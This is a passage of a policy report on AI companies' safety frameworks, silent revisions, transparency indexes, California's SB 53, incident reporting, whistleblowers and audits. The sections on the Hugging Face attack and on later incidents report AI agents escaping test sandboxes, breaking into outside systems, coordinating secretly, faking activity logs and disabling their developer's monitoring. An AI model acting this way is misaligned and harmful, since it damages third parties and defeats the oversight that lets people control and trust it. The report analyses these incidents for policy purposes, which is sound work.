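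Some changes removed numbers that outsiders could have checked. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next version compared progress with "historical rates" and dropped the example of doubling, while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. In June 2026, xAI dropped a requirement that a model be dishonest less than half the time on a particular test and replaced it with a general statement about acceptable risk.

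Zhu's figures do not so far show that California's penalties for breaking commitments have led companies to weaken them. Weakenings made up 78% of changes to existing commitments in revisions completed before the law took effect and 72% in those completed after. The figures also show no clear benefit to readers from the duty to justify changes, since the strict silent revision rate was 60% before and 67% after. Each period had too few revisions for either comparison to show what the law caused.

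Companies were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict count, which treats a change as silent if the company did not state its direction, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Weakenings were silent more often in seven of the eight revisions that came with an account of the changes. On the lenient count, which treats a change as silent only if the company did not mention it at all, the shares were similar, at 33% and 30%. When companies did mention a change, they more often left out its direction if it was a weakening.

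Zhu considered two explanations from research on organizations. The first is that employees may describe the changes they had in mind and overlook smaller ones that followed from them. This could explain why so many changes are silent, but not why changes that weaken a framework are more often silent than changes that strengthen it. The second is that organizations may advertise the rules they add and say less about the ones they relax. Zhu thought the second explained this difference better, but did not accuse any company of hiding changes deliberately. The same pattern could arise because the people who write a company's announcements are proud of its new safeguards.

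Longer explanations did not necessarily help readers identify more of the changes. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about its February 2026 revision and explained at length why it was giving up its promise to pause development even if competitors did not. Readers still could not fully identify 58 of the 86 material changes (67%) from this account. For example, Anthropic did not mention that it had removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind had the lowest share of material changes that readers could not fully identify, 48%, for a revision that it explained in 358 words.

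Accounts with more separate items tended to have lower silent revision rates, with a rank correlation of −0.58 (−1 would mean that the rate always fell as the number of items rose). But the correlation was only −0.13 when Zhu divided the number of items by the number of changes to be explained. Eight revisions are too few to show whether itemized lists help.

### How far to trust the silent revision figures

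*Silent Revision* is a preprint, and its results depend on thousands of small judgments about wording. Anthropic's Claude models first coded every commitment. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 individually and accepted the other 466 after checking a sample of 45, which led to one correction. Zhu later rechecked every commitment where new runs of the AI coding disagreed with the earlier result. Nobody else independently coded the documents, and Zhu also wrote the coding rules and formed the hypotheses.

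The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% in the later review, mainly because Zhu reclassified many silent changes as partly announced. This rate depends heavily on whether a vague hint counts as a partial announcement. That choice doesn't affect the strict rate, which fell only from 67% to 64%.

As a further check, two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material, but much less about whether the company had announced them. On a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.59 and 0.60 on announcements, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. They still found strict rates of 52% and 55% in the sample, compared with 58% under Zhu's coding. The finding that companies fail to announce more than half of their material changes is therefore more reliable than the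 exact figure of 64%.

The confidence interval is also probably too narrow. It treats the 392 changes as independent, although all the changes in one revision share the same explanation, and it ignores coding errors. Zhu had no comparable figures for other industries, so nobody knows whether 64% is unusually high for company policies.

Using Claude creates a possible conflict of interest because Anthropic's framework was one of those studied. However, Anthropic's results were not unusually favorable, and Zhu released the documents and the coding so that others can repeat the work with human readers.

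### Transparency and safety indexes

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) ranked companies on a much wider range of practices in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. They checked whether 13 companies disclosed 100 kinds of information about their main models, from the sources of the training data to the number of users. They asked companies to report on their practices, and gathered the information themselves for six that did not. One of the researchers, Rishi Bommasani, was also a lead writer of the California working group's report.

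The average score was about 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies revealed least about their training data, computing power, and how people use their models. They were more willing to publish tests of their models' abilities and risks, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

The fall in scores from 58 to 41 doesn't prove that companies became more secretive, because the researchers changed many of the questions and added new companies. Particular cases are better evidence. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies that prepared their own reports also scored considerably higher, so the scores partly reflect the effort companies put into reporting.

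The index provides little information about catastrophic risk. A company earns as much credit for disclosing how much water it used in training as for naming the outside organizations that tested a model for dangers. IBM's score of 95 means it is very open about its models, but doesn't show that they are the safest.

Five of the most important developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from an excellent one. If so, publicity may discourage the worst practices without creating the competition to improve that supporters of disclosure laws hope for.

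For the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, seven experts graded nine companies from A to F in six areas, including risk assessment and safety frameworks. They used public documents and companies' survey answers, with evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company did better than D+ on "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity.

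The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as the main news in the index and a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had replaced it. The finding agrees with Zhu's results but is not fully independent of them, because it is partly based on the same revisions.

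These grades depend more on personal judgment than Stelling and colleagues' scores do. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute published only the averages, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed. The grades can also be hard to interpret. None of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had published a full safety framework, yet in that area Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D- while DeepSeek and Mistral received an F. The institute says the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect their country's regulations, so the ratings are a poor guide to what the companies chose to do.

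The publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is not neutral about regulation either. The news items listed alongside its *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* include the early 2026 launch of a multimillion-dollar national campaign for AI regulation, and one of the seven reviewers leads an organization that also campaigns for regulation. An industry group might have chosen different indicators and stricter or milder standards, though this does not make the grades wrong.

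The table compares the results for the seven companies that had revised their frameworks. The last column gives each company's strict silent revision rate, combining all of its revisions that Zhu could include.

| Company | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | Framework grade (Future of Life Institute) | Silent revision rate, strict (Zhu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | 62% |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | 57% |
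| Meta | 21% | C- | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | 63% |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded | 86% |
| xAI | 16% | D | No account published |
| Naver | 10% | Not graded | 71% |

Anthropic and OpenAI score highest on both measures of framework quality. The graders used different methods and looked at different versions, so their agreement makes this result more credible. But both companies left more than half of their material changes partly or wholly unannounced, so readers may not be able to follow how even a relatively detailed framework changes.

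### What the documents cannot reveal

Stelling and colleagues measured whether frameworks contain certain promises and how firm those promises are, while Zhu measured whether the promises stay the same. Neither study tested whether companies keep their promises. A company's actual precautions may be stronger or weaker than the ones it publishes.

Stelling and colleagues give xAI as an example of the second problem. The company had promised to publish test results, but released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, where developers usually report them. An earlier draft of its framework had also set specific danger thresholds, and Grok 4's results in cyberattack tests exceeded them. The final framework, published in August, left out the thresholds and did not mention that the company had proposed them.

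Nobody has tested whether companies with better frameworks cause less harm. Stelling and colleagues suggested that better frameworks might substantially improve safety, but they could only assume a connection. The most capable models need the strongest precautions, so a company can rank first and still pose the greatest danger. OpenAI came second in both gradings, yet its agents broke into Hugging Face in the same month the newer grading appeared. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the grades do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

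Published promises can still be useful as a record. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers have little reason to mislead the public, because regulators can use their published statements against them if they prove false. This deterrent depends on somebody discovering that a statement is false. The paper also mentions an assessment for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the testing organization METR access to their most capable internal models. Unlike comparisons of documents, such assessments can provide evidence about the models themselves.

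### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes that companies should have to list every material change to a commitment, say whether it makes the commitment stronger or weaker, and let readers check the list against the text. California requires only a justification, so a company can explain why it revised its framework without identifying each commitment it changed. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to state how and why a framework has changed, but a general description may be enough.

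Anthropic already goes further for some revisions by publishing a redline, a copy that marks every addition and deletion. Zhu checked one redline in detail and found that it showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries omitted two of them in part or in full. But Anthropic did not publish a redline for its largest revision, in February 2026.

Zhu suggests that a redline would automatically satisfy the proposed duty. This seems too generous, because a redline gives a corrected date the same prominence as a canceled promise and doesn't show whether a change strengthens or weakens a commitment. A redline with a short list of the important changes would serve readers better.

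Listing the material changes in a revision would be modest work for large frontier developers. The eight revisions that companies explained averaged 49 material changes each. If an employee needed 15 minutes to describe each change, the list would take about 12 hours, plus time for lawyers to check it.

A stronger objection is that outsiders can list the changes themselves if they have both versions. Software can compare two documents in seconds, and Zhu has shown that AI models can help sort the results. The EU's AI Office could do this now, since it receives each updated framework within five business days. But old versions do not always stay public. Anthropic withdrew three earlier versions of a separate compliance document and left up a list of the changes between them, so readers cannot check whether that list is complete. Requiring companies to keep old versions online would cost almost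 nothing and might help researchers as much as a list would.

Developers have mostly defended their right to revise their promises. Anthropic said its February 2026 revision aimed at "more realistic unilateral commitments that are difficult but still achievable". Microsoft said it had changed its review schedule to match its legal obligations. Stelling and colleagues cite the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which argues that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors accept weaker safeguards. Others have argued that rigid commitments can distort how a company assesses risk.

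These arguments have some force, because a company that discovers a flaw in one of its tests should be able to replace the test. But they do not justify leaving readers to find the change themselves. Anthropic publicly explained why it dropped its promise to pause, and it published redlines of its changes, which shows that a company can defend an unpopular change in public and publish a complete record.

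A mandatory list would make each weakened promise easy for journalists to find, so a company might respond by making fewer precise promises. Requiring a minimum level of detail, such as a measurable threshold for each catastrophic risk, would limit this effect. New York's office could consider both requirements under its existing powers.

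## The first year of California's law: incidents, confidential reports and whistleblowers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. California officials said SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, and the public learned of it because both companies announced it. When the state sued OpenAI in November, it relied mainly on older laws that apply to every business.

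### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when run as agents, programs in which an AI model pursues a goal over many steps without supervision. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on a more capable, unreleased model. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safety filters that normally block cyberattacks, and it relied on an isolated test environment to contain the agents. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports, based on OpenAI's account, that the agents got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently in search of the answers to the test. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to attack a real company.

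The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Department of Justice's lawsuit, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. In late August, the research organizations METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

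Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. OpenAI said it had not realized it had lost control of them until Hugging Face told it about the attack.

OpenAI also limited what the independent investigators could examine. The investigators covered 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and corrected the failure. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but weak evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand.

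### Why the state did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require harm that the attack did not cause.

Developers must report unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or loss of control of a model, only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI lost control of its models, but nobody was hurt. The agents were apparently looking for test answers.

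Developers must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. This incident involved a type of conduct the Act lists as dangerous, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but the harm was far below the Act's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reads the rule as requiring harm above that threshold. This is the more natural reading, though one could argue that a small harm is enough if the same behavior might have caused a much larger one.

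Only the rule on deception might have applied. It covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

In July, Arnold and Llerena were unsure about the deception because nobody had reported whether the agents tried to hide what they were doing. The METR investigation later found evidence that they did. The agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs.

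The exclusion for evaluations probably did not apply either, although KQED reported that it did. The exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking ability.

The remaining condition is that the attack demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought this the hardest condition to meet, because the attack did little financial damage and fell far short of mass death or destruction. However, the agents carried out an autonomous cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, both of which are on California's list. Hundreds of them worked together without the developer noticing. OpenAI said the attack was evidence that capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

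There was therefore a reasonable case that the attack was reportable, and it became stronger after Snow spoke. The state could have reconsidered when METR and Redwood published their findings. Instead, a spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true but does not explain why this incident did not meet the test on deception.

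The deception rule also has a practical flaw. A company must work out whether its model was deceptive and whether the danger has increased before it knows if it has to file a report. Arnold and Llerena object that the purpose of reporting is to find these things out. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws will have the same problem when their reporting duties begin in January 2027.

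### Whether earlier drafts would have covered it

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would probably have required a report. It covered any loss of control that caused financial or property damage, even if nobody was hurt, and investigating a break-in and repairing systems usually costs the attacked company money. A developer could have disputed what counts as damage or as loss of control, but OpenAI would have found it difficult to deny a loss of control. According to the state's complaint, it later told the Attorney General that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

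The July draft would also have required developers to tell the state when a model first reached one of their own danger thresholds. In the weeks after the attack, OpenAI began treating an upcoming model, Astra, as having reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it paused some internal work on the model (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI announced this voluntarily.

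A report on the Hugging Face attack would have added little by itself. Developers have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, so OpenAI's report would have been due around 5 August, two weeks after it told the public. The law also requires little information in the report. Arnold and Llerena list many questions that such a report could leave unanswered, including how hard it was to escape the test environment, how long OpenAI took to notice and whether there had been earlier incidents like it.

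A wider rule would have been more useful for the earlier incidents. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents had taken over a German website. If OpenAI had discovered the incident at the time and been required to report it, California would have had a warning before July. But the rule would not have helped if OpenAI missed the incident, since the reporting deadline starts only when a developer discovers an incident.

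Some people blamed Newsom's veto of the stricter SB 1047. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack because it gave the state several ways to act. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said SB 1047 would have let California start working on mandatory audits and duties to prevent loss of control. Wiener had earlier told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong. He was running for Congress at the time and had good reason to defend both bills.

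SB 1047 would have required developers to take precautions and let the Attorney General ask a court to stop them, so it might have made a careless test less likely. But an outside auditor checking a company once a year could easily have missed a weakness in one test environment. Newsom's office answered the criticism by noting that he had signed SB 53, which a spokesperson said "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

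### OpenAI's call for a stronger law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's post, which proposed a duty to monitor models "under training or evaluation for potential serious incidents". OpenAI defined such incidents as conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

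This definition closely fits the Hugging Face attack and does not require anyone to be hurt. The proposal also went beyond disclosure by requiring companies to monitor their models whether or not they published anything.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. After the attack, it strengthened its safeguards, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". A law requiring the same of its competitors would impose similar costs and delays on them. Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed for the article, said that OpenAI might be able to absorb such costs more easily than its rivals.

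OpenAI could benefit from the rule and still be right to propose it. Anthropic said in July that its models had also escaped test environments and entered the systems of three outside organizations. If several companies have the same problem, a rule for all of them makes more sense than leaving each to decide how much to spend on containment. The rule's wording would matter, because a duty to monitor would achieve little if a company could satisfy it with the kind of monitoring that failed in July.

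### The Attorney General's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month. In a release on the subpoena, the California Department of Justice said it was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law. Members of Congress had also asked OpenAI for important records, with little success.

Bonta sued on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. The title page of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims, one under each of those laws. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so a breach of SB 53 could still become relevant to that claim, even though the state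 did not make SB 53 a separate basis for the lawsuit.

In its unfair competition claim, the state alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it developed and tested its models, and that it let agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. The state also claims nuisance, arguing that unsafe testing endangers the community because it could do more harm to companies, public bodies and ordinary people online than good to society.

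California is therefore using general law to enforce something close to the safety duty that legislators left out of SB 53. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* quotes Bonta's simple statement of the duty: "Don't do things that can hurt people without proper safeguards in place." Neither older law was written for AI testing, so a court will have to decide after the event what proper safeguards are. Developers would find it easier to follow a specific rule that they could read beforehand.

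The state wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the penalties would total $400,000, less than the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The court might count many more violations, for example by treating each misleading statement separately, but for a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change its practices would probably matter more than the penalties.

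The state does not explain in its complaint why it chose these laws. One likely reason is that its emergency office had already said that OpenAI did not have to report the attack. Another is that the nuisance claim lets the state ask a court to end a danger, while SB 53 provides only for penalties.

Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", a number that comes from what OpenAI told his office about losing control of its agents during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor, and the state says OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all of them.

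OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the state seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the leading developers had found, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. He said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. The steps he mentioned included detailed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying when agents depart from the company's instructions, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

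The incidents at Anthropic and Meta support Pusateri's point that the problem is not unique to OpenAI, but they do not show whether OpenAI misled people about its precautions, as alleged. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

### How OpenAI's public statements affect the case

OpenAI's published safety statements are central to the allegation of deception. The state says the company assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in environments secure enough to contain them. It contrasts these assurances with the July attack and with warning signs that OpenAI allegedly missed or ignored in the weeks before. It would be harder to accuse a company of misleading the public about its precautions if it had never described them.

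The state also uses OpenAI's own warnings to argue that the attack was foreseeable. The company has written about the risk of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. According to the Associated Press, the state cites later disclosures in its complaint too. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. About a month later, it published research suggesting that more capable models are harder to supervise.

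This supports the theory that published promises help officials hold a company to account, but it is weaker evidence for mandatory disclosure because OpenAI made many of these statements before SB 53 existed. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its "own internal policies", which may differ from its published safety framework. If OpenAI broke a promise in the framework, the state could have sought penalties under SB 53. The nuisance claim does not depend on OpenAI having published anything.

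The case also gives companies a reason to be less candid, because the state's complaint quotes OpenAI's own research and incident reports. Arnold and Llerena warned in July that when reporting is voluntary, companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that do not. Mandatory reporting would reduce this disadvantage, since a careful company would no longer be the only one to admit its failures.

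OpenAI has so far continued to publish. On 16 September, it adopted a policy of disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint. The policy goes further than SB 53 requires, but OpenAI can withdraw it at any time.

### What the public still cannot see

By mid-November 2026, the public knew of several cases in which AI agents had escaped or undermined their developers' controls. The table shows where the public accounts came from. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that neither the Hugging Face attack nor the similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta triggered California's law.

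| Incident | Public account |
|---|---|
| OpenAI agents took over a German website in May | Reuters, in September (Mission Local) |
| OpenAI models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June | The state's complaint, among others (IBTimes UK) |
| An unreleased OpenAI model escaped a test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub | OpenAI, the day before it took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack (KQED) |
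| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic models entered the systems of three outside organizations | Anthropic, in July (Engadget) |
| Meta models broke out of containment | Meta (The Next Web) |
| Agents inside OpenAI were able to disable monitoring | OpenAI, in October (Associated Press) |

Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, so the state may have received some that the public doesn't know about. The October case seems closer than most to what the rule on deception covers, because agents interfered with their developer's monitoring. If OpenAI reported it, the public will learn of the report in January 2027 at the earliest, when the state publishes its first anonymized summary.

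When KQED wrote about the attack in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed failures of containment. The other developers may have had no such failures, not noticed them or kept quiet about them. KQED contrasted this with California's data breach rules, which require a hacked company to reveal that it lost people's data. No rule required the developer whose agents carried out the attack to tell the public.

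Outsiders also cannot easily check which companies SB 53 covers. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could identify only two frontier developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI as a large one. Other companies may well have crossed the thresholds. SB 53's transparency reports do not have to state how much computing power a developer used, and California keeps no public register like the one New York is planning.

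Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose committee helped shape the bill, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Her remark is not evidence that companies are breaking the law. One case that may deserve attention is xAI's June revision of its framework, for which Zhu found no published justification.

Redactions limit what people can learn even from the documents that companies must publish. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to the Attorney General's subpoena with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders. OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons for the redactions. But if the state's account is right, even an official with legal power to demand records could not get a full list of incidents within several weeks, and readers of a redacted safety framework have much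 less power to ask for more.

The summaries of risk from internal use could have been the state's best source of warning. The Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing of an unreleased model, so OpenAI did not yet owe a transparency report for that model. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* sets out the usual three-month schedule for the summaries, under which the state should have received two from OpenAI before the attack. Nobody outside the government and the company can say whether it did, or whether either summary mentioned the danger of testing models with their safeguards switched off.

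The rule requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. If the assessment is superficial, the summary will be too. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has a reason to do fewer or weaker assessments if it must report each one and the law sets no minimum standard.

Some of this secrecy is sensible. A report might describe a weakness that an attacker could use before the company fixes it, and a company may tell the state more if competitors cannot read it. These reasons apply mainly to technical details, so they do not explain why the state could not publish the number of reports it received each quarter or confirm which companies had sent their internal-use summaries. Arnold and Llerena also question restrictions in some state laws on sharing internal-use assessments with other governments, since a small state agency may lack the expertise to act on them.

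### What companies could disclose about internal use

California requires developers to assess the risk from internal use but does not specify what their summaries must contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, an April 2026 paper by Jacob Charnock and three colleagues, proposes four categories of information to include. The last column of the table applies each category to OpenAI's July test.

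| Category | Examples from the proposal | What it might have revealed before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research ability; large differences from released models, for instance in hacking | How much better the unreleased model was at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Usage | The tasks models perform; how long they work without human direction | How long agents ran before a person checked on them |
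| Safety mitigations | Monitoring systems; whether the developer has tried to fool its own monitors | Whether monitors could detect an escape |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; planned responses to worrying behavior | What staff were supposed to do about irregular activity |

Under the proposal, the public would get general or redacted summaries, while regulators and trusted outside organizations would get the details. For example, a company could tell the public that its models help write code, but tell only the regulator which parts of its training process those models can change. It could tell regulators immediately how a new model relates to earlier ones and publish that information after a short delay. Developers would update their test scores after each major change to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever came first. The 90-day limit would fit California's three-month schedule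 well.

The main objections concern trade secrets and competition. If rivals saw a sudden increase in the computing power a company uses internally, they could infer that it has made a breakthrough and rush to catch up. Charnock and his colleagues would handle this by publishing less precise figures. They admit they cannot remove the risk to a company's reputation if regulators find its practices worrying. Reputational risk is a weaker reason for secrecy than trade secrets or competition, because regulators need to know about worrying practices.

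The best evidence for giving outsiders detailed access is the work of David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. He could hardly have found them from a public summary, which might have stated only that the company monitored its agents.

The proposal may also miss cases like the July attack. Charnock and his colleagues define an internally deployed model by the sensitive work it does for the company, such as AI research, generating training data or evaluating other models. The OpenAI agents were themselves being evaluated. A rule based on this definition would need to state that it also covers models under evaluation, especially when the developer has removed their normal safeguards.

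### Whistleblowers

Employees who know what happened can tell the state what a company's summary leaves out. SB 53 gives them more protection than they had before, which LawAI considers one of the Act's achievements. The Act now protects any employee who reports a breach of it to the authorities with reasonable cause to believe the breach occurred. Breaches include a missing incident report, a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and a large developer's failure to keep a promise in its safety framework.

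The Act's additional protection for reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law applies only to covered employees, whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks this definition could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, or only a few members of the safety team. A court may have to decide, and until then employees must guess whether they are covered before they report such a danger.

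Suppose an OpenAI engineer noticed in May that agents under test were reaching the internet. If OpenAI had promised in its safety framework to keep such tests isolated, the law would protect the engineer for reporting a breach of the framework, whatever their job. Otherwise, the law would protect the engineer only if they were a covered employee and had reasonable cause to believe that the escape created a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Nobody could have known in May whether the agents might cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so a cautious engineer might well have said nothing.

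LawAI makes a similar criticism. Under the Act's definition, an employee who warns of an accident expected to kill 49 people is not reporting a catastrophic risk, while New York's general whistleblower law covers serious danger to a single person. The high threshold may prevent some vague or exaggerated reports, but employees can rarely estimate the number of victims, and the state can dismiss an unfounded report after reading it.

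The Act does not protect contractors or outside evaluators, whom legislators dropped from the bill. OpenAI let METR and Redwood publish their findings on the July attack, within limits that it set. An evaluator who reported something outside those limits could lose future access. The headline of Winshell's article called the Act's protections an "illusion".

The right to report a breach of the Act covers every employee. Employees can also contradict a company's public claims about safety, at least when they report to the authorities. Large developers must update their boards every quarter on internal reports and the company's responses, which makes it harder for a manager to suppress a complaint. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages and ask a court to stop it. Once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the retaliation, the employer has to prove that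 it would have acted the same way without the report.

The state's own penalty for retaliation is much weaker: at most $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. A developer that wanted to silence somebody would worry more about a lawsuit or bad publicity. Employees also do not know what will happen after they report a danger that breaks no law. LawAI notes that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behavior, and the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene.

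Many employees nevertheless spoke out in 2026. More than 1,000 people at leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development, and the state's complaint quotes a warning by current and former OpenAI employees about losing control of AI. Such general warnings carry less risk for an employee than revealing details of a particular incident. When Bonta announced the lawsuit, his office asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. In August, a coalition of 15 states had asked OpenAI to protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. OpenAI could agree to protect contractors and outside evaluators too, without waiting for California to amend the law.

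## Audits, powers to stop a model, and legal challenges

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, no law required an outsider to check how OpenAI ran its tests, and California officials had no power to shut down a model immediately. Governments are now adding audits, safety standards and emergency powers to disclosure rules, although many of these are still proposals. Congress could override the disclosure laws, and xAI is asking the courts to block one of them on free-speech grounds.

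| Addition to disclosure | Weakness it addresses | Where | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly compliance audit | Nobody regularly checks whether companies follow their frameworks | Illinois | Starts in 2028 |
| Standards and a register for auditors | Companies could hire unqualified or friendly auditors | California | Enacted; SB 813 takes effect in January 2027 |
| Office that can write rules | Frameworks can be vague | New York | Law takes effect in January 2027 |
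| Power to demand information and restrict models | Officials see only what companies send them | European Union | In force |
| Safety standards set by the state | Companies choose their own limits | California | Recommended |
| Emergency stop orders | Publishing a risk does not halt a dangerous model | California and Congress | Recommended or proposed in bills |

### Auditing a company against its own framework

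Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a move away from relying only on documents that developers write about themselves. According to the official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the law also sets rules for the auditor's access and for reporting, keeping and publishing the results.

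An auditor would probably begin by listing every promise in the company's framework. The auditor would then look for evidence that staff had kept each one, such as dated test results, records of who approved a release, and interviews with engineers. If the company promised to test a model before releasing it, but the test results date from a week after the release, the company broke its promise. The auditor would also check that the framework covers every topic the law lists.

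Suppose Company A makes 40 precise promises and keeps 38, while Company B makes five vague ones, such as "we will test as appropriate", and keeps them all. The auditor must report two breaches at A and none at B, even if A takes much better precautions. The auditor can fault B for leaving out a required topic, but not for setting a danger threshold so high that no model will reach it.

Financial auditors have less of this problem because they check a company's accounts against standards that the company did not write. Illinois has no equivalent standard for AI safety. Audits could even make frameworks vaguer, since a company can avoid a bad report by promising less or by deleting a promise it expects to break. Zhu found that companies often weaken or remove commitments when they revise their frameworks.

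Even so, Illinois's yearly audits of each company will fill a serious gap, because California's Attorney General has no regular way of finding out that a company broke its framework. New York's new office could make those audits more demanding by writing rules on how detailed a framework must be. If a company uses one framework in all three states, any detail New York requires will also give the Illinois auditor more to check.

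### Auditors' independence, access and competence

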